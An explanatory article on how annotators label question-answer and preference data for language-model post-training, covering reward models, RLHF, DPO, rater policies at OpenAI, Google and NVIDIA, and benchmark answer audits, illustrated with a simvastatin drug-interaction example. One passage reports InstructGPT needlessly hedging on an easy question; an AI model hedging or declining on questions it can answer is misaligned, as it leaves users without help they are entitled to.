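# How question-answer and preference data are annotated, and what annotators' limited expertise teaches language models

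## How labelled answers train a language model

Annotation is the work of writing, comparing or scoring answers so that a language model can learn which answers count as good. Paid annotators produce two main kinds of data. A question-answer pair is a question with an answer that is used either as an example for the model to imitate or as a reference for marking the model's own answers. A preference pair is two answers to the same question, with a label recording which is better. Many of the questions come from specialised fields such as medicine, law and science, in which many annotators have no training. They still have to label these questions, so they rely on features anyone can see, such as length, fluency, formatting and a confident tone. The model learns from the resulting labels in the same way as it learns from sound ones.

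Labels matter because a language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pre-training, developers train it on an enormous collection of documents to continue whatever text it receives. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but isn't much use for answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, known together as post-training, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only gone through pre-training, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and ended among fragments about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through post-training, replied with two sentences saying that Bush was president and when he served.

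Post-training also has to select from what a model has learned. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. This selection is based on annotators' labels, which works as long as the annotators don't share the misconception.

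### One question and two answers

Suppose a patient who takes simvastatin, a common cholesterol-lowering drug, gets a chest infection and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to also take the antibiotic clarithromycin. The model produces two answers.

Answer A: "Yes, you can take these together. Clarithromycin treats the infection and simvastatin lowers your cholesterol, so they don't interfere with each other. Keep to your usual dose and finish the full course."

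Answer B: "I can't be sure without knowing your other medicines, but I don't think you should take these together. Clarithromycin may raise the amount of simvastatin in your blood, which can damage muscle. Please ask a pharmacist or doctor before you start. They might pause the simvastatin or choose a different antibiotic."

Answer A is wrong, as the official US drug label makes clear. The body breaks down simvastatin with an enzyme called CYP3A4. Clarithromycin strongly inhibits that enzyme, so simvastatin accumulates and the risk of muscle damage rises. Severe muscle damage, called rhabdomyolysis, can injure the kidneys and has in rare cases killed patients. The August 2023 revision of FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Zocor, a brand of simvastatin, lists clarithromycin among the strong CYP3A4 inhibitors that must not be combined with the drug. If a patient must take such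 an inhibitor, the prescriber should suspend simvastatin until the course is over.

The case is not unusual. According to Medsafe (2014), New Zealand's medicines regulator, the most commonly reported simvastatin interactions occurred after someone on long-term simvastatin started a macrolide antibiotic (clarithromycin's class) or an azole antifungal for an acute infection.

A pharmacist would catch the error at once. A generalist, meaning an annotator without training in the question's field, has to choose between a clear, friendly answer and a reluctant one. This is one of the easier cases, since a generalist could find the drug label with a search engine in ten minutes, whereas many specialised questions have no such document to consult.

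### What an annotator can do with the question

An annotator can write an answer for the model to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on the question followed by the written answer, and each training step raises the probability that the model assigns to the next token (a word or piece of one) of that answer. Lambert credits this stage mostly with teaching format and the basic habit of following instructions, but the model also picks up the answer's content. If a generalist writes something like answer A from a vague memory of a leaflet, the model is trained to produce that instead of the correct warning a pharmacist would have written.

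The annotator can also choose between two answers, A and B. Rafailov and colleagues note that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is a large part of their appeal. Limited expertise also affects this kind of data most easily, because someone who could not have written either answer can still choose one. Unlike a written answer, a choice trains the model with a judgement of the whole answer at once, and it supplies an example of what to avoid as well as what to do.

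The remaining option is to score the answer, either with a single mark, say from 1 to 7, or with a set of marks against a rubric, a list of specific criteria that often carry points. A rubric for the simvastatin question might give five points for advising against the combination, two for naming muscle damage as the risk and one for sending the patient to a pharmacist or doctor. Answer B gets all eight points and answer A gets none. Whoever writes the criteria needs to know the pharmacology, but the person marking mainly needs to read carefully.

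### From choices to scores

During training, a language model writes far more answers than annotators could review. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices, and use its predictions in place of their judgments. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built theirs from a fine-tuned language model. They removed the final layer, which produces words, and trained the model to output a single score instead.

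Annotators supply choices, though, and a reward model has to supply scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the formula turns the gap between them into the probability that an annotator picks A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

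Suppose the reward model currently gives the confident answer a score of 2.0 and the hedged one 1.0. With this gap of 1, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the confident answer is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. With equal scores it would be 50%, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores would not change it.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices annotators made. It does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded choice. The lower that probability, the more the label moves the scores, whether or not the label is right. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the push towards A has a strength of 0.27, the probability the model had given to B. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the push towards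 B is nearly three times as strong, at 0.73, the probability the model had given to A.

If 70 out of 100 annotators pick answer A, the gap in scores that best fits their choices is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in A's favour. The score therefore measures how often annotators would choose an answer over the alternatives. Truth affects the score only to the extent that annotators can recognise it, so a false answer that most of them prefer gets the higher reward.

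### Two ways to use the preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a marker. The language model writes an answer to a question, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No annotator sees any of these answers. Left alone, this process would hunt out whatever strange text happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. What the algorithm maximises, on average, is

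$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the probability of that answer under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. At that price, an answer that has become about 22,000 times likelier than it was at the start (a log-ratio of 10) loses 0.2 points of reward. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages the model from giving one high-scoring answer to everything.

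Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known mathematical result: for any reward function, one can write down exactly which language model maximises the expression above. They turned the equation round, so that the reward appears in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

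The term $Z(x)$ takes a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the question. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same question, so $Z(x)$ cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. The remaining expression contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute directly, so a developer can train on the preference pairs in one stage.

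Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push when the model's current ranking of the pair contradicts the label. Suppose the label favours A and $\beta$ is 0.1. Once training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied gap in reward is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14, which implies a 53% chance that an annotator would choose A. Further updates raise that chance. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as existing methods for controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies its advantages as much simpler implementation and more stable training.

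The two methods differ less in annotation than in training. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that DPO omits the reward model and the reinforcement learning but still uses annotators' judgements. A wrong label on the simvastatin pair would be used in training under either method.

### How OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues described their annotators in unusual detail in their paper on InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They screened candidates by checking whether they agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers. They also marked candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. None of the listed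 criteria concerned knowledge of medicine, law or any other specialised field. Of the 19 annotators who later answered a survey, 17 had an undergraduate or master's degree and none had a doctorate.

The training set for supervised fine-tuning held about 13,000 prompts with answers that annotators had written, and the set for the reward model held about 33,000 prompts. For each reward-model prompt, an annotator gave each of four to nine answers an overall mark from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. Ranking collects preferences efficiently, since ordering nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

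While collecting training data, the researchers told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed that priority for the final evaluations. Under the training instruction, an annotator who could not tell that answer A in the simvastatin pair was false would probably have preferred it, because A settles the patient's question and B doesn't. The researchers mention in a footnote that annotators were generally to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. But that rule only works if annotators notice what they don't know, and answer A looks like something anybody could judge.

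Annotators who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and whose labels were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarisation project had agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so these are respectable figures for a task that depends heavily on taste. But they don't measure correctness, since two generalists can agree on a wrong answer. Because of cost, most comparisons in the data also had only one annotator, so there was no second label to check them against.

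Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained with these labels, to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, 85% of the time. But InstructGPT also tended to hedge on easy questions. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately. The researchers suspected that this came partly from their instructions to reward humility about what one knows, which led annotators to favour hedging and the reward model to learn that preference. Annotators therefore won't always favour the more confident answer. With different instructions, those who cannot check the pharmacology might choose answer B because it is more cautious, which would be right for simvastatin, though the same preference would lead them to the wrong answer about the pumpkin.

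### What developers have added since

RLHF is now one of several components of post-training. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last method, a program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and the result becomes the reward. *PaperGym* (2026) describes this as the dominant form of post-training for reasoning. The method almost entirely removes the annotator's taste from the reward, though somebody still had to get the known solution right. The program checks only correctness, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and length among the other things one may want to reward.

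For questions with no such check, developers increasingly use model judges, which are language models prompted to compare or score answers in place of a person. A judge can choose between A and B as an annotator would, or it can mark each criterion in a rubric yes or no, and a formula then combines the marks into a single reward. Some developers mix the approaches. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric marks, a global score and checks by code in one reward. On the simvastatin question, code could confirm that an answer stays under 150 words, while the judge would assess whether it contains an adequate warning.

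Models also produce labels that other judges learn from. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains and tests small judges on yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. These labels are cheap, and the small judges can then mark answers in bulk. But the test measures agreement with GPT-4o, so a small judge gets full credit for repeating one of GPT-4o's mistakes.

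A current model judge may well reject an answer that says clarithromycin and simvastatin can be taken together. To check that it marks this question and thousands of less familiar ones correctly, a developer needs someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one without relying on the judge. Checking the rubric and any reference answer (the answer recorded as correct for marking) takes the same expertise.

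Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which helps show when this requires expertise. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, give evidence about a fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Someone who says which of two poems is more pleasant may need no qualification, and a representative sample of the public may be the best panel available. Answering the simvastatin question means giving evidence about a fact. Coyne argues that annotators for such questions should be judged on whether they are in a position to know the answer, and that designers may have reason to exclude those who are not. Demand for such annotators has created a market for specialists with training or professional experience in the question's field.

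## Choosing who judges which questions

A developer with a mixed batch of questions to label has to decide who judges each one. The simplest arrangement is one pool of generalists who take the questions as they come. A developer who adds specialists has to check that they know their field and send them the right questions. Annotators also need a rule for what to do with a question they can't judge.

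Letting annotators skip questions they aren't qualified to judge improves the labels only if someone better qualified receives those questions. Otherwise, skipping avoids a bad label but removes the question from the data. Annotators paid per completed item also lose money each time they skip. In late 2024, Google reportedly stopped letting some of the people who rate its chatbot skip such questions.

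### Google and GlobalLogic

Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, rate answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. Until December 2024, their guidelines told them to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Then, according to internal guidance viewed by the news site TechCrunch, the instruction became "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which retells the TechCrunch report.

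One contractor objected that they had thought the point of skipping "was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters do many kinds of tasks and give feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. It also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that it uses them in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because someone who doesn't know a subject can still comment on formatting. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark released the same week that tests whether answers are accurate with respect to a given text.

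Google's argument about formatting is reasonable, but in the simvastatin example the wrong answer is also the more readable one. If the rating form separates style from accuracy, and Google discards the accuracy marks that come with a note, the new rule does little harm. If the form has only one overall mark, or nobody reads the notes, a mark given for readability also counts as a mark for the medical advice. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* lists truthfulness among the factors that contractors assess, so they were judging more than style.

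The statement about algorithms is also only partly reassuring. Even if no rating ever trains Gemini, Google uses the ratings to judge its systems, and it could prefer the worse of two versions because raters liked its smoother wrong answers. Averaging over thousands of ratings removes random errors but leaves a preference that most raters share. Measuring how much accuracy suffered in practice would require comparing ratings made under the old rule and the new one.

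### Degrees and working conditions

GlobalLogic did have highly educated staff. It had long employed "generalist raters" for Google search, and in 2023 it began using "super raters" on Google's AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which cites a report by WIRED. Many super raters hold master's degrees or doctorates, according to PhoneArena, and they rewrite answers as well as evaluating them. But a doctorate in history doesn't qualify a super rater to judge an answer about simvastatin. Without a way for raters to pass questions on, a developer pays for advanced degrees but has many of the people who hold them judging questions outside their fields.

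Some of these raters were also in dispute with their employer for much of 2025. In February, Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint involving Levario, a super-rater task lead, who said that GlobalLogic had introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. In April, GlobalLogic employees released a letter demanding better pay parity and job security, according to The Nation (2025). The company declined to comment to the magazine. By September, WIRED's sources said that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 contractors within about two months, after workers had pressed for better conditions and tried to unionise. The size of the whole workforce isn't public, but an organiser who works with the raters told The Nation that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

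It is hard to say how this affected the ratings. But experienced raters take their knowledge of the guidelines with them when they leave, and people who fear for their jobs probably have less reason to admit that they can't judge a question.

### Recruiting by field

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took a more deliberate approach. Their dataset, which the chip maker NVIDIA released openly, holds 40,476 preference samples in four subsets, and three of the subsets have an entry requirement of their own. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

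| Subset | Samples | Share | Additional entry requirement | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | None | Scale AI |
| STEM | 4,918 | 12.2% | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language | Translated |

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them independently judged each sample. About 59% of the STEM annotators were in the United States. The code annotators were more spread out, with about 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

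The guidelines tell annotators outside the code subset to flag any task that requires writing or understanding non-trivial code, and to leave it unrated. This skip rule works better than most because a person who can't program can usually see that an answer contains a long program. It doesn't rely on annotators to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, unlike the old GlobalLogic instruction and OpenAI's instruction for InstructGPT.

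For medicine and law, Wang and colleagues went further and excluded the questions. Annotators in every subset flag requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, even when the user presents the request as fiction. Under these guidelines, the simvastatin question would get no label. This prevents bad labels in fields where wrong answers do some of the worst damage, but developers who train on the dataset have to find labels for those fields elsewhere.

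The entry requirements are also fairly coarse. STEM includes both bridge design and enzyme chemistry, and a degree in one may be of little use in judging questions about the other. A more direct check would be to test candidates on gold questions from the field, for which specialists have already determined the correct labels, and admit those who get enough right. The earlier HelpSteer project did something somewhat similar, with a training course and preliminary assignments that annotators had to pass before joining.

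Even a specialist can have a chatbot do the work. The HelpSteer3 guidelines allow internet searches but forbid annotators to use language models, and both vendors took measures to prevent it. Reviewers can tell little from the label alone, since "answer B is slightly better" looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. The one or two sentences written to justify each preference give them somewhat more evidence. If the cheating goes undetected, the developer pays specialist rates for another model's opinion and records it as human judgement.

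It is unclear whether recruiting this way produces better judges. The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better answer. That is around ten points above the best earlier reward models. But the dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor and had more varied prompts, so the gain can't be credited to the specialists alone. STEM annotators also agreed with one another about as closely as the annotators of the general subset did, so agreement rates don't show whether specialists judge better.

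Wang and colleagues offer a different argument for specialists. They note that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hired specialists, directly or through vendors, although these companies had the strongest models to label data with. This is only indirect evidence about the quality of the labels, because it shows what the laboratories were willing to pay for. The demand for specialists has supported a market of suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals for AI work.

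It is less clear how much the annotators themselves earn. In statements that Wang and colleagues report in an appendix, Scale AI says that its pay is fair and competitive and depends on the project, the expertise required and the local cost of living, and Translated says that its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, cites a 2025 investigation by Equal Times in which Scale AI workers in the Philippines reported pay below the legal minimum and no health insurance or paid leave. Those workers labelled data for self-driving cars, so their experience doesn't show what a chemist earns for comparing answers, but it is a reason not to rely only on a vendor's general statement about pay.

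### What routing costs

Routing means sending each question to the kind of annotator who can judge it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs, each takes ten minutes to label, and 15% of them need a specialist. Generalists cost $31 an hour and specialists $111. Labelling every pair once takes about 1,667 hours and costs about $51,700 with generalists alone or $185,000 with specialists alone. If only the 1,500 specialised pairs go to specialists, the total is about $71,700, for 250 hours at $111 and 1,417 hours at $31. That is about $20,000 more than using generalists alone, or roughly $13 for each specialised pair.

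Someone has to sort the pairs first, which adds about $2,600 if a generalist spends 30 seconds on each. Sorting mistakes are a larger worry. Sending a tenth of the ordinary pairs to specialists by mistake adds about $11,300 but doesn't harm the labels. If a tenth of the specialised pairs go to generalists instead, the project saves $2,000 but gets 150 labels from people who couldn't check the answer. At these prices, it makes sense to send doubtful cases to specialists. The simvastatin question is one such case, since it's written in everyday language and a sorter might take it for an ordinary health query.

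This estimate is probably too low. Specialised questions may take longer, and at twenty minutes each the routed total rises to about $99,400. Using three annotators for every pair, the minimum in HelpSteer3-Preference, would triple either total. Routing would still be far cheaper than hiring specialists for every question.

### Letting a model choose the pairs

Instead of sorting questions by subject, a developer can have a model judge label all the pairs and then send people only the labels that look wrong. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs, and the developer ranks them by the score of the answer GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A gap near zero means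 the reward model found no clear pattern to apply, and a negative gap means the label goes against the pattern.

The procedure reverses the most strongly negative labels without human review. People then label a batch of pairs starting just above those, where mistakes should still be common. For the next round, the developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the GPT-4o labels that fitted best. The developer repeats the human labels several times in the training data so that the far more numerous machine labels don't outweigh them, and leaves out many of the doubtful pairs. After about five rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

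Xu and colleagues tried this on two existing datasets, conversations with an assistant (HH-RLHF) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). On the conversations, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. For each human label on the conversations, the procedure gained about 16 times as much accuracy as picking pairs at random.

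In smaller experiments by the same researchers, five rounds of retraining with no human labels raised accuracy on the conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels, but without repeating them or holding back doubtful pairs, accuracy reached 75.8%. The full procedure, which did both, reached 87.7%. A developer who pays specialists for a few hundred labels and simply mixes them in with the rest may therefore gain almost no accuracy.

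At the rates above, specialist labels for 6% of 10,000 pairs would cost about $11,100. However, nobody in this experiment consulted a specialist. The human labels came with the datasets, and "accuracy" means agreement with those labels. The results show that a developer can cheaply reproduce the judgement of a given group of annotators, which is useful mainly if the group knows the subject.

The procedure finds labels that don't fit the pattern, so it works when the model judge is mostly right, which it may not be on specialised questions. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers the reassuring answer in 90 out of 100 questions about a certain drug interaction. The reward model will learn to prefer reassuring answers to such questions, so the 90 wrong labels will look reliable. The ten correct labels will stand out, and the procedure may reverse them. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample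 of the reliable-looking labels at the start, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data and could easily miss a rare topic.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels as examples for the model judges. For each new pair, the system finds similar pairs that people have already labelled and includes them in the judges' prompt. Several language models then judge the pair repeatedly, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the system combines their verdicts. A pharmacist's label on the simvastatin pair could therefore improve the labels on many other drug questions, but a generalist's mistake on it would spread just as easily. This makes the choice of annotator more important for the examples than for ordinary pairs.

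### The expertise problem

Underneath all this is a simplification in the usual mathematics. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the standard assumption: each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population, so it makes no difference which annotator supplied it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, dropped that assumption. In their model an annotator's reliability depends on the person and on the pair in front of them. For the two simvastatin answers, the chance that an annotator correctly prefers B is

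$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\lambda\,(r_B - r_A))}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two changes. The scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ are now the true values of the answers rather than a reward model's estimates, and $\lambda$ is the annotator's reliability on this particular pair. At $\lambda = 0$ the annotator chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows they pick the better answer more consistently. If B is better by 1, a pharmacist with a reliability of 3 chooses it 95% of the time, and a generalist with a reliability of 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. Matching the pharmacist would take a majority vote of roughly 270 such generalists, which would cost about $1,400 at the earlier rates, compared with $18.50 for the pharmacist's one label.

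The expertise problem is that the developer doesn't know these reliabilities and has to work out whom to ask about what. To see how much the choice of annotator matters, Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four annotators with different specialities. The annotators compared short stretches of behaviour by a simulated robot, and a learning algorithm used their choices as its reward. In a walking task, the final reward averaged 259 when the algorithm picked an annotator at random for each comparison, and 890 when it always picked the one who knew most about that comparison. In the other task, balancing a pole on a cart, the averages were 396 and 756, but results varied so much over the five runs that this is much weaker evidence.

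Some comparisons fell between specialities, so none of the four was reliable. The researchers tried to avoid these by pairing similar stretches of behaviour, which raised the walking reward to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing reward to 580. A similar difficulty arises with language models. Two answers to one question usually belong to the same field, but a question about how to tax a settlement for a medical injury may need both an accountant and a lawyer.

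Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that their simulation gave the algorithm information no developer has, namely which annotator was best. The annotators were also formulas and the tasks were simple, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a chatbot would improve with better routing.

The most reliable annotator isn't necessarily the best one to ask. One reason is cost. Another is that someone who never makes a mistake shows which answer is better but not by how much, whereas an annotator who errs more often on close pairs gives some indication of how far apart the answers are. Two later papers therefore propose choosing annotators by what their labels are likely to contribute. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a method that looks one question ahead and picks the annotator whose reply should most reduce the error in the current estimate. In *Active Teacher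 Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues describe a system that plans several steps ahead, weighs each annotator's cost against the value of the information, and chooses when to stop asking and act on what it has learned. They also show how to estimate annotators' reliability from their choices. In a simulated task of recommending conferences to researchers, their method did better than methods that asked for a fixed period or didn't choose between annotators.

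However, the newer method can't represent how an annotator's reliability varies by subject, which the 2022 model was meant to capture. It gives each annotator a single reliability, so a pharmacist would count as equally dependable on drug interactions and contract law.

All three approaches also assume that no annotator does worse than guessing. That suits random error, but not a question like the simvastatin one, where many generalists will make the same mistake. If 70 out of 100 of them choose A, the wrong answer, the reliability that fits their choices is about -0.85, which is worse than guessing, so these approaches can't represent it. Asking more generalists only makes the wrong label look more certain. To find out that they do worse than chance, a developer needs some pairs for which a specialist has already settled the answer.

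## Writing questions and reference answers in specialised fields

A developer can get questions and reference answers by paying contractors to write them, collecting them from online forums, or having a language model generate them and asking people to check the results. Non-specialists can get answers wrong with each method, though in different ways.

Contractors who make up their own questions tend to ask things they can answer, so the data contains few questions on specialised subjects. When they do write about one, their mistakes are harder to notice. An annotator who compares the two simvastatin answers can at least see that they contradict each other, but a contractor who writes answer A from memory has nothing to compare it with. A colleague who reviews it for spelling and tone will approve it.

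Forums supply many answers that readers have already voted on. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities, including ones for medical and legal questions, and treats the comment with the higher score as the better answer. It includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later, because older comments collect votes just by being visible for longer. This removes one distortion, but the voters may still lack the expertise to judge the answers. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the person who asked can also mark one reply as accepted. This works fairly well for programming, where the asker can run the code, but a patient who asks about simvastatin could only test the reply by taking the drug.

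Generated data was unreliable at first. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 examples from 175 hand-written tasks, and it produced about 52,000 new instructions with answers. In a check of 200 of them, 92% of the instructions made sense as tasks, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Models are much better now, which in one respect makes the checker's job harder. When a current model occasionally makes a mistake about a drug, the answer is as well written as its correct ones, and a generalist who has just approved forty good answers has little reason to question the next.

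Some questions have several acceptable answers, and a rubric can then take the place of a single reference answer.

### GPQA

Rein, Hou, Stickland and colleagues (2023) created *GPQA*, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a clever person with a search engine was not meant to be able to answer. They built it partly to study how people might supervise models whose knowledge exceeds their own. Their method is still a good example for anyone who needs reliable reference answers.

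A freelancer who had a doctorate in the field, or was working on one, wrote a question with four options and explained why the correct option was correct. Another specialist in the same field answered it, then read the explanation and criticised the question. The writer revised it, and a further specialist answered the revised version and commented on it. Finally, three people with similar qualifications in other fields tried to answer it, so a physicist might get a question on organic chemistry. They could use any website but no language models, and spent an average of 37 minutes on each question. Writers earned bonuses when the specialists got a question right and when the people from other fields got it wrong.

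The specialists chose the reference answer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, when guessing would give 25%. The outsiders were very able people who searched for more than half an hour, yet they beat guessing by only about nine percentage points. This is a problem for any annotation project that relies on generalists looking things up, at least for questions at this level.

The gap is weaker evidence that the reference answers are right. Specialists wouldn't agree with them so much more often than outsiders do if many were arbitrary, so most of them must reflect real knowledge of the field. But specialists matched 65% of the answers, and the mismatches could all be specialists' mistakes or all be errors in the reference answers. Rein and colleagues discounted cases in which a specialist read the explanation and recognised a clear mistake of their own, which raises the figure to 74%. That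 still leaves about a quarter of the answers without a specialist's endorsement. Agreement after reading the writer's explanation is also weaker evidence than reaching the same answer alone, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could also win a specialist over.

Most developers report scores on a subset of GPQA called GPQA Diamond. It contains 198 questions that most outsiders got wrong and for which both specialists chose the reference answer, or one chose wrongly but later understood the mistake. Specialists score 81% on it and outsiders 22%. Both figures are partly due to how the questions were selected, which is why outsiders score below chance.

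In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on the Diamond questions. A model can hardly match 92% of the reference answers if many more than 8% are wrong, unless it saw them in training or shares the writers' misconceptions. The Diamond answers are therefore probably mostly correct, and the double check by specialists seems to have been worth its cost.

### Humanity's Last Exam

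For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI sought more questions in far more fields, and allowed much less time for checking. They collected the questions from specialists around the world and offered a prize pool of $500,000 for the best ones. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. If the models failed, the question went to human reviewers. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached review. The final benchmark has 2,500.

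Reviewers judged whether a question suited its field and was hard enough. They did not have to verify the contributor's full explanation of the answer, called the rationale, if that would take more than five minutes. A second round then selected the best questions. Five minutes is oddly short for questions meant to be among the hardest in their subjects. In that time, a reviewer can see whether a rationale is coherent and well written, but these are surface cues, so the reviewer is in much the same position as a generalist reading answer A.

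In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It checked the reference answers using one of its agents, Crow, and independent specialists. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 percentage points). According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, research supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

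One of the disputed questions asks how long a pharmacist may keep using a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard cited in the rationale and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that pharmacists should use ampoules immediately, and an outside specialist agreed. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The reference answer is oganesson, of which laboratories have made about five atoms. Chemists expect it to be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave as a noble gas at all. This is more a trick question than an error, and a contributor could plausibly have written it after watching models answer several sensible questions correctly.

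FutureHouse had used its own tool for the audit, and a striking result would reflect well on that tool, but the organisers still took the criticism seriously. In the September 2025 revision of their paper, Phan and colleagues report expert disagreement of 15.4% for the benchmark overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health questions, based on a fresh review of those subjects. They add that the 18% becomes 25% if a single dissenting specialist is enough to flag a question, which is close to what FutureHouse found.

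Much of the dispute is about how many specialists it should take to overturn an answer. Requiring more than one protects good questions from one reviewer's mistake, but in a narrow field the lone dissenter may be the only reviewer who has worked on the problem. Neither rule is obviously right, and a benchmark's error rate means little unless we know which one its auditors used. Phan and colleagues also compare their figure with disagreement among physicians on difficult health questions. The comparison is fair for questions on which medicine has no settled view, but those questions shouldn't have a single reference answer.

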